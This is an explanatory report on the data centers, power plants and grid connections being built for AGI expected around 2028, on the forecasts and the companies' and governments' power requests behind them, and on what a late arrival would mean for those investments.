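# Power plants and data centers built for near-term AGI, and what happens to them if AGI comes late

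## AI data centers, their power supply and what a late arrival would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, although companies define it differently. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Several AI companies have planned for one or the other to arrive around 2027 or 2028, and they and some governments have called for data centers, power plants and grid connections to match. That construction is called the AI buildout. Engineers measure its size in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

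These plans rely on a forecast date, which may slip. A late arrival means that transformative AI, or the revenue expected from it, comes later than the date assumed in planning an investment or policy. Nobody has established that this will happen. AI is advancing fast at the end of 2026, and some forecasters have moved their dates closer this year. But serious forecasts still differ by about twenty years, and much of the equipment now being installed takes years to build and is hard to move afterwards.

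### From the chip to the power line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and building permits, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. This hardware consists of graphics processors (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs, with hundreds of thousands of them on the largest sites. The building that holds the chips also has cooling equipment, backup batteries and cabling. A substation at the edge of the site steps high-voltage electricity down to a voltage the building can use. Transmission lines bring that electricity from power plants elsewhere, unless the owner builds on-site power, meaning generation beside the data center that serves it directly, with or without a grid connection.

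Chips are the quickest part to add. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* assumes that a chip starts operating about three months after it is sold. The largest campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A typical data center takes two to three years, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The grid takes longer to expand. New transmission takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and a grid connection can take ten in the established European data center hubs. Delivery times for transformers and cables have also lengthened. The utility must also study how the new load would affect its network and plan the upgrades, which takes three to seven years according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026). Construction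 times vary most for power plants, since a solar farm can take a year or two and a nuclear reactor ten or more.

A new transmission line takes four to eight years, so a company that wanted one for AGI in 2028 had to start it between 2020 and 2024, when hardly anyone was planning gigawatt campuses. A line that a utility starts now will open between 2030 and 2034. Companies can time chip orders and buildings fairly closely to the expected AGI date, and stop them if it moves, but they can do neither with a transmission line. Bashir and colleagues observe that the computing work behind a transmission project may have moved or changed by the time the project wins approval. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data center capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030.

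### Training and inference

What a site needs from the grid also depends on whether it does training, which makes a model, or inference, which runs the finished model for users. In training, as Bashir and colleagues describe it, tens of thousands of processors run one computation in lockstep, so they pause and resume together, for instance to save a copy of the half-finished model. The site's demand can then change by tens or hundreds of megawatts in a second. Grid operators, by contrast, have for a century relied on having millions of customers whose small fluctuations cancel out. Training campuses are also large, from 300 MW up to a projected 10 GW. A 10 GW campus would equal about 12% of peak demand on the main Texas grid and 39% of New England's.

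Inference looks more like the light industry that utilities are used to supplying. Deployments today typically draw 10 to 30 MW each and connect to local distribution lines near cities, and their demand follows users' daily activity. Bashir and colleagues expect inference to outgrow training because it earns revenue, while training only costs money. They leave open where inference will happen. It could spread over many small sites if response speed matters most, or stay on the training campuses if the data are too large to move. They think a mix is most likely.

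If AGI comes late, a remote campus meant to train a 2028 model stays useful only if its owner can serve paying customers from it. That seems technically possible, since Epoch AI lists experiments, training and deployment as uses of the same data centers.

### The scale at the end of 2026

As of November 2026, the largest AI data center in operation was the New Carlisle campus of Amazon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It had about 1,037 MW of IT power, the capacity needed for computing hardware alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch usually adds about 20% for cooling at sites owned by hyperscalers, the companies that own very large cloud data centers,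 such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, so New Carlisle as a whole may need about 1.2 GW at its peak. These are outside estimates, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two is very uncertain.

The five largest campuses by planned size should all be complete by the end of 2028:

| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
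| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Together they come to about 9.1 GW. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though power grows more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites in Epoch's dataset held only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026.

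Electricity totals for data centers usually include ordinary cloud services, so AI's share has to be estimated. Bashir and colleagues cite worldwide data center use of about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and an International Energy Agency projection of roughly 945 by 2030. Average demand would therefore rise from 47 GW to 108 GW. Wu and colleagues expect AI to drive the largest share of the increase. American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 325 to 580, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity.

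Capital spending is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion in 2025, up 84% in a year, according to Quartz (2026), and in May 2026 projections for that year were $600 billion to $700 billion. By October the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, based on the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of that goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud equipment. Bashir and colleagues, who add Oracle to the four, put the year's spending at 45% to 57% of revenue, a proportion once found only at utilities, which, unlike these companies, have regulated prices and customers who mostly cannot leave.

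OpenAI's Stargate program with Oracle and SoftBank had about 7 GW of planned capacity in May, with an estimated investment of more than $400 billion, Quartz reported. That is roughly $57 billion per gigawatt.

### Three ways to miss the date

The capability itself may come late. Suppose a company opens a 2 GW campus in 2028 to train a model that can take over most office work, but the model and its successors until 2035 are good assistants that still need a person working with them. The campus works as designed, but until then the company lacks the product it built the campus to create. Such a delay can also be deliberate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed holding back superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

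AI capability could also arrive on time but revenue follow slowly. If an AI could settle insurance claims as well as any human adjuster in 2028, insurers might still need five years to rebuild their procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes, and they would buy little of it until then. Even if adoption is fast, competition can keep investors' returns low. If several laboratories sell equally good models, prices fall toward cost and customers keep most of the gain. So far revenue has kept up with capability. The AI Futures Project calculates that the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, but warns that this relationship need not hold.

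AGI may also arrive on time but need less computing than planned. If researchers learn to train and run a human-level model on a quarter of the chips their employer ordered for it, 1.5 GW of a 2 GW campus would go unused until demand for electricity caught up. That could happen soon, since cheaper AI could attract many more buyers, but nobody yet knows how many.

### What the forecasts date

Nearly all published forecasts are about AI capability, not revenue or electricity. Much of their disagreement comes from using different milestones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no models could do things people cannot do themselves (Fortune, 2025). This is a loose standard, because a system could meet it in mathematics alone without affecting most office work.

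*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a more precisely defined milestone called the Automated Coder. This is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario, moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thinks it is equally likely to come before or after the new date.

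In August the AI Futures Project reached similar dates from three measures: the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, the leading company's revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the third, let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is 2 today, thinks that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and assumes that companies no longer need human coders when *u* reaches 20. *u* − 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and ends in spring 2028. The group's full model, in which the doublings get shorter, gives somewhat earlier dates.

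The starting value is uncertain because much of the evidence comes from surveys of AI companies' own staff. A study by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low. Starting at 1.2 would delay the result only to about spring 2029, while a doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it to early 2030. The forecast therefore depends more on the trend continuing than on the starting value.

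Comparing events with the original scenario gives a similar answer. The group judges that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and at 75% the Automated Coder would come in mid-2027. But coding is only part of intellectual work. The project's nearest equivalent to AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for that was November 2028, according to figures a reader quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project update. Another of the group's forecasters found its model overconfident and cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All these dates are conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down.

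Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In early September, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was February 2033, according to another reader in the same discussion. In spring 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, with a middle estimate of 2039, again assuming no slowdown.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives the latest dates, with medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI that did all this work at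 ten times the cost of human labor would not count, even if it used a lot of electricity. The forecasts are for when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does.

Both medians apply only if AGI comes before 2100, and the median respondent gives that an 80% chance. If it does, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Combining these numbers gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though combining medians this way is only roughly valid. The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In April and May, its members forecast how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their medians were 3 to 4 hours, and an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. But AI is improving fastest at software, so a forecast about every desk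 job could be right even if the one about software was too cautious.

The newest evidence favors the earlier dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators spent eleven weeks with the company's staff and internal data. Their central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively credits AI's help with research for about 80% of the current acceleration. These findings make a date like 2028 more plausible but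 do not establish it, since they concern one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Three arrival dates cover most of this spread. Arrival here means that transformative AI exists and is bringing in the revenue its builders expect. The on-time case is 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median and when most of the largest campuses now under construction should reach full size. Arrival in the early 2030s, in line with the Metaculus date, would be a few years late. By then the chips of 2026 would be old, and transmission lines begun in 2026 would just be opening. Arrival in the 2040s, near the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, would be a long delay. Owners would have replaced their chips several times by then, but a power plant that opened in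 2028 could still be running.

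## What AI companies and governments asked for

The main public requests for AI power were made between mid-2024 and late 2025, two to four years before 2028. Some cover the electricity for a single training run, others cover all the AI data centers in the United States, and the largest covers every new American power plant. Only some of the requests depend on a date for AGI.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

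Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He used AGI to mean models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, estimates how much hardware and electricity continued growth would require. A cluster is a set of chips linked to work on one computation.

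Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and drawing about 10 MW. The computation used to train leading models had been growing about threefold a year, or tenfold every two years. He allows 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking, and extends the line:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the largest cluster | Power |
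|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, more than a fifth of what the United States generates.

The trillion-dollar cluster in this table arrives around 2030, three years after Aschenbrenner's date for AGI. (His $1 trillion figure for 2027 is the whole world's AI investment that year.) He thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less. The trillion-dollar cluster would be used to train and run superintelligence, or to reach AGI if that turns out to be harder than expected. So on his reasoning, if AGI came a few years late, it would need more power.

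In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed powering a 100 GW AI cluster with natural gas. The shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to run almost 150 GW of generators, and he calculated that about 1,200 new wells would supply the cluster. Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could drill them in ten months. He estimated that the power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build. He also wanted exemptions from environmental review, federal control over permits for transmission lines, and federal land. He argued that national security required this because, if America did not build the clusters, Middle Eastern governments would, and they might seize the machines or let China steal the models.

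Aschenbrenner predicted a 1 GW cluster for 2026, which is close to the size of the New Carlisle campus today. The 10 GW cluster he predicted for 2028 looks much less likely on one site, because the largest campus due by then should have less than a quarter of that capacity. He correctly expected turbines to be harder to get than gas. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the wait for the largest turbines has reached six years.

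### Five gigawatts in five years

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, began a series on the same subject that June. *Compute in America* (2024) aimed to build AI computing in the United States, power it with new energy technologies, and develop the security to protect it. In the second part, published in October 2024, the institute argued that staying at the forefront would probably require being able to build 5 GW clusters within five years.

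In the paper, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta start from the finding that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Developers can achieve some of that growth without a bigger cluster by training for longer or keeping the chips busier. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as powerful, because training lasted 95 days instead of 15 and the chips ran at 33% of their peak speed instead of 20%.

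These savings have limits. Even perfect use of the chips would increase training compute by only another factor of 2.5. Longer training could add a factor of 4.4, but a run of more than about 14 months makes no sense because the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Together, the two give a factor of 11, enough for about 18 months if demand grows fivefold a year. After that, clusters have to grow, reaching about a million chips and 5 GW by 2030. Fist and Datta also cite a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a single 5 GW supercomputer as early as 2028.

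They estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while forecasts showed American generation growing by only 30 GW. Much of that growth would be wind and solar power, which they considered mostly unsuitable for data centers that run day and night. They therefore recommended on-site power, at first from existing nuclear plants and gas turbines and later from small reactors and geothermal wells.

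In early 2025, *Special Compute Zones* proposed zones where the federal government would speed up construction of clusters of at least 5 GW, eventually totaling tens to hundreds of gigawatts. A White House "czar" would coordinate the work, and agencies would survey federal land for sites. The president would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, to provide loans and to move data centers up the queue for turbines and transformers.

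In return, companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments. The Institute thinks they underinvest in security because whoever spends heavily on it falls behind competitors. It thinks faster access to power is the most valuable thing Washington can offer them, because a power shortage leaves expensive chips idle. By its figures, a data center cost about $45,000 per H100 to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity cost about 5% of that yearly amount.

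### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting public comments for an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer as a person does, and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. On its website, Anthropic wrote more firmly that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

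In the same submission, Anthropic asked for a national target of 50 GW of additional power for the AI industry by 2027. It projected that training one leading model would by then take about 5 GW, spread over networked clusters. It proposed faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines and the use of federal property. It warned that without the power, American developers might move abroad or postpone research. Anthropic told the government that powerful AI would be built during the current presidential term and asked for the power on the same timetable, though it did not calculate the 50 GW from the date it expected powerful AI to arrive.

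Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) delayed the timetable by a year. It put a 2 GW training run in 2027 and the 5 GW run in 2028, and asked for at least 50 GW for American AI by 2028, now as a total rather than an addition. It gave no date for AGI or powerful AI.

One of the two ways Anthropic reached the 50 GW figure was to compare outside forecasts for 2028. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast about 80 GW for AI computing hardware worldwide, 56 GW of it in the United States. RAND, a policy research organization, had extrapolated from chip production to get 117 GW worldwide. America accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, and half of 117 is about 58. At least 50 GW is therefore a reasonable estimate from both forecasts, if America keeps its share. A 2023 forecast had put worldwide AI demand in 2028 at only 14 to 19 GW.

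Anthropic also cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that all American data centers would need 74 to 132 GW of capacity in 2028. Their average use would be about half that, 37 to 66 GW.

Anthropic also estimated power demand by adding up training runs. It assumed that a "handful" of leading companies would each train on 5 GW in 2028, for a total of 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five companies. It expected inference to need about as much power or more, bringing the total to 40 to 50 GW or higher. This total depends heavily on the number of companies, and would be 30 GW with three companies and equal power for inference.

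Several documents agree on 5 GW per training run partly because they draw on the same few companies. Anthropic cites its own projections, a law firm's summary of what leading AI companies expected, and the Institute for Progress article, which in turn cites the reported plans of Microsoft and OpenAI.

Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take 18 to 24 months to build, so a site meant to operate in 2028 needed its permits in 2026. But new transmission projects had taken more than ten years on average since 2005, and utilities typically took four to six years to approve the connection of a new power plant, which Anthropic wanted to cut to two or three years.

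Most of Anthropic's proposals for training sites would bypass state and local authorities. Companies would build on Defense and Energy Department land in western states, which is exempt from local zoning. Agencies would study the environmental effects of data centers in general before anyone chose a site, so each project would need only a short further review. The Energy Department would become a partner in the transmission lines, which would let it approve them in place of state regulators. Anthropic envisioned lines of a few dozen miles, which developers would pay for instead of other electricity customers. As a last resort, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect a site.

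For inference, which needs many smaller sites, Anthropic proposed federal loans and easier permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants across the country. Makers of transformers and circuit breakers were reluctant to expand because they feared that AI's demand for power might weaken, so Anthropic suggested that the government guarantee their loans. It also suggested that the government promise to buy transformers and turbines for a national reserve whenever prices fell below a set level. If AI demand came late, taxpayers would bear part of the manufacturers' loss.

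Anthropic gave national security and prosperity as its reasons. It noted that China had brought more than 400 GW of generating capacity online in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States.

### OpenAI's 100 gigawatts a year

OpenAI presented a first set of proposals in late 2024. States would create zones with faster approval for data centers, wind and solar farms, and dormant nuclear reactors, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI Economic Zones for data center permitting*.

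OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025) made a broader case and set no national target. It emphasized that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of all existing American capacity, and had 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the United States had none. As evidence of demand, OpenAI reported that the number of ChatGPT messages was doubling every eight months. The company asked for faster permits, and for quicker grid connections for data centers that agree to use less power at peak times. Like the Institute for Progress, it wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to secure turbines and transformers.

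It also asked for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. Under a guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower cannot, which makes borrowing cheaper. The guarantees would also make chipmakers more confident of finding buyers, but the government would bear part of the loss if AI revenue came too late to repay the loans.

A month later, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office to propose a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year. That is roughly double the 51 GW the United States added in 2024. The target covers replacements for closing power plants and growth in ordinary demand as well as AI. Lehane does not say how much is for AI, so the target cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 50 GW, which is a total for AI alone. He also gives no end date. At 100 GW a year, new construction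 would equal the country's entire existing capacity of 1,251 GW in under thirteen years.

His list of tools is longer than the one in September. It includes extending a tax credit for chip factories to transformers, AI servers and AI data centers. Congress would also create a stockpile of copper, aluminum and other materials, modeled on the petroleum reserve. Large customers could connect to the grid before the utility finished its upgrades if they agreed to use less power when the grid neared its limits. Labor was also short, and OpenAI's plans for the next five years would take an estimated 20% of the country's existing skilled tradespeople, such as specialized electricians and mechanics.

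Lehane's reasons are competition with China, industrial growth and the number of people already using AI. An internal OpenAI analysis estimated that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic output over three years. *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a public summary OpenAI issued the same day, links the company's need for power to the doubling of its weekly users, from 400 million to 800 million in seven months. The letter mentions AGI only when stating OpenAI's mission. Lehane writes that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, the most important date in the letter's argument.

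### Which requests depend on an AGI date

| Request | Amount | Target date | AGI date in the argument | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | 100 GW for one cluster | About 2030 | 2027 | AGI and national security |
| Institute for Progress, 2024 | Clusters of 5 GW each | Within five years | None | Growth of training runs, economic lead, security |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 50 GW added for AI | 2027 | Late 2026 or 2027 | Powerful AI, keeping developers in the country |
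| Anthropic, July 2025 | At least 50 GW for AI | 2028 | None | Growth of training runs, competition with China |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | No total | None | None | Competition with China, industry, rising use |
| Lehane, October 2025 | 100 GW a year for all uses | None | None | Competition with China, industry, rising use |

Only Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's March submission openly gave an AGI date alongside their requests for power, and both also made national security arguments. The figures in Anthropic's July report extrapolate the size of training runs and do not use an AGI date, though Anthropic may still have expected powerful AI in 2027 when it wrote the report. A late AGI would weaken these figures only indirectly, for example if disappointed investors stopped paying for larger runs.

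OpenAI's case hardly depends on AGI. A reader who thought AGI was thirty years away could still accept every step if they believed that people would keep using more AI and that China's power plants were a good reason to build American ones.

Other people have sometimes linked the Institute's work to AGI. ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview with Fist, Datta and a former White House official, introduces the Institute's series as a study of how to ensure that AGI is invented in the United States. But the Institute derived its 5 GW figure without assuming when AGI would arrive, and the figure would be the same if the million-chip clusters of 2030 produced only better assistants.

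### What the US government adopted

President Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure on January 14, 2025, in his last week in office. It opened federal land to very large AI data centers and aimed to have them running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Ben Della Rocca, the official ChinaTalk interviewed, helped write it. The Institute for Progress thought the order took many of the right first steps but objected to its requirement that the sites use only clean energy, arguing that gas would have to supply much of the power at first. It also thought the security rules were too weak and that the order lacked a plan to speed up permits or relieve the turbine shortage.

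The Trump administration replaced that order on July 23, 2025, two days after Anthropic published *Build AI in America*. The new order's covered projects include data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand or whose developers commit at least $500 million. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available, and it allows loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. It drops Biden's clean energy requirement, and gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment qualify for help.

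The same day, the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan justifies faster permits and a larger grid mainly by citing competition with other countries, above all China. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the permitting measures and noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission. However, neither the plan nor the July order adopted the number or set any other target in gigawatts.

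According to Anthropic's summary, Trump's earlier nuclear orders aimed for 300 GW of new reactors by 2050 and gave regulators 18 months to decide on applications. Most reactors on that schedule would open long after 2028, whatever happens to AI.

The government had reason to be careful with totals for AI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's energy policy, cites an Energy Department finding that major projections of additional data center demand by 2030 range from 35 to 108 GW. Building for the high figure would create about three times as much new capacity as needed if demand matched the low one.

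Federal agencies have since begun to use these powers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In November it lent $1 billion for the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy all of the plant's output for 20 years, at an above-market price, according to the Institute for Progress. The loan can therefore be repaid even if AGI comes late, as long as Microsoft can pay for the power over those 20 years.

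Grid connections are harder for the federal government to speed up, because states and utilities have traditionally controlled how large customers connect. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to take charge of connections for customers above 20 MW and write standard rules. Lehane welcomed the request in his letter a few days later. In December the commission ordered PJM, the operator of the largest American grid, to write clear rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. The Institute for Progress had recommended such shared sites as the fastest way to 5 GW.

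### Britain

The British government, which started from a much smaller base, created AI Growth Zones through its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Data centers in these zones get faster planning approval and help with grid connections. The Compute Roadmap, published that July, forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centers by 2030. The government expected each zone to reach at least 500 MW by then and at least one to exceed 1 GW.

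The economic case for these zones depends more on using AI than on training the most powerful model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* argues that the largest gains are in productivity, public services and innovation across the economy. It also argues that Britain needs more computing than it has, and that the government's early steps are not enough. A data center that serves British hospitals and companies can earn money from today's AI, so its owners depend less on when AGI arrives than the owners of a 5 GW training site do.

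Europeans also raise security in this debate, but mostly because they fear depending on other countries' computers. Phillips-Robins et al., in a June 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than the Amazon-Anthropic campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. They expect even the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia only to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

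## The argument for building early, tested premise by premise

The requests for more power differ in size and date, but most of them rest on some version of one argument:

1. Transformative AI is near.
2. It needs very large amounts of power.
3. The country or company that has the power first gains a lasting advantage.
4. Data centers, power plants and lines take so long to build that work must start before anyone knows the date.
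5. Markets and normal permitting will not deliver them in time.

Someone who accepts all five premises should want construction to begin now, with government help. Without the fifth, companies might still be right to build early, but at their own risk. Without the third, there is much less reason to hurry, since a country that finished its data centers in 2032 instead of 2028 would lose little more than four years of benefits.

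### Whether AGI is close, and how much power it needs

Forecasts differ too widely for anyone to state the first premise as a fact. Proponents do not need to, because even a 20% chance can justify preparing if being unprepared would do enough harm. A greater weakness is that the meaning of AGI can shift between the first premise and the second, and the argument works only if the AI that is near is also the AI that needs the power. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital announced that AGI had arrived, in an essay included in Climateer Investing's *Sequoia Capital* (2026). Sequoia counted agents that can work alone for long stretches, such as coding agents, as "functionally AGI". By that definition the first premise is true, but that is no reason to build another 100 GW, because those agents already ran on the data centers that existed then.

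The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) compares forecasts of AI's power demand to the American coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Data centers used about 4% in 2023. Lovins estimates that the technical efficiency of AI roughly quadruples each year, and he warns of an overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

So far, people have used AI more as it became more efficient. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* confirms that power use per AI task is falling at an unprecedented rate, yet data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025, and use by AI-focused centers rose even faster. The agency expects AI-focused centers to triple their power use by 2030. If energy per task fell to a quarter in a year while total energy use doubled, people would be running eight times as many tasks. *The AI Power Surge*,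 from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap models, the industry expected wider use and kept its building plans.

The efficiency of chips used for training has improved more slowly than Lovins's figure for AI as a whole. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips do 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, while the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled annually. If those trends continue, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), one training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, and American AI data centers could need 100 GW altogether. All of American industry used 120 GW on average in 2025.

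But these are extrapolations, and a late AGI is one reason they could prove wrong. A laboratory that stopped enlarging its training runs and replaced its chips with ones 40% more efficient each year would need about half as much power after two years.

### Whether the first builder keeps its lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies have only a limited time to set the terms of competition with China, because AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power among nations. On this view, the leader could use AI to speed up its research and widen its lead.

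Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that no single threshold in AI development would make a country all-powerful, and that competitors would copy whatever the leader built. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, for example, lasted just four years. A defender of the premise can answer that AI helps design better AI, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, while a bomb doesn't help design a better bomb. That makes a growing lead plausible, but not necessarily a permanent one, since rivals can also steal models or learn from using them.

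Even if a lead in AI would last, a lead in power may not produce it. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast of an American lead on chips. Its *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's AI computing and puts two-thirds of that into one national effort, while the leading American project alone has 15% to 20% of the world total. Epoch AI has calculated that if the American government pooled the country's chips under one organization, a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, otherwise expected around 2030, could happen by the end of 2027. That is roughly 3,000 times the computation used to train a recent leading model. The project would cost a smaller share of national output each year than NASA did during the Apollo program, and chips would run short before power did. If winning by 2028 mattered that much, pooling existing chips would be faster than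 building new power lines.

Companies have a competitive reason to build early. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes a hypothetical company that has no competitors and is certain AI will be as important as the internet. It would wait for some revenue, see how its cooling systems performed and put power plants in the right places. Real companies hurry because a rival may otherwise take the land, power and workers. Overbuilding can then be a rational defense, since only companies rich enough to survive large write-offs can keep up. This competition explains the speed of construction without assuming that the world benefits from it.

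### China's 429 gigawatts

People who argue that America is falling behind most often cite OpenAI's figures for 2024, which show China adding 429 GW of capacity and the United States adding 51 GW. These figures measure what the new power plants could produce at full output. According to Delaware Valley Journal, wind and solar made up 83% of the Chinese total, while coal and gas made up only 54 GW. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *China's solar capacity installations grew rapidly in 2024* puts utility-scale solar alone at 277 GW.

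A solar farm produces nothing at night, so a gigawatt of solar yields much less energy than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear power. The following estimate assumes that each kind of plant runs at close to its recent Chinese average:

| New Chinese capacity, 2024 | Rated capacity | Assumed average output | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 GW | 14% | 39 GW |
| Wind | 79 GW | 24% | 19 GW |
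| Coal and gas | 54 GW | 50% | 27 GW |
| Hydro, nuclear and other | 19 GW | 40% | 8 GW |
| Total | 429 GW | 22% | 93 GW |

The low-carbon plants in this table would produce about 580 terawatt-hours a year. That is consistent with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025), which finds that China added more hydro, nuclear, solar and wind generation in 2024 than Germany uses in a year.

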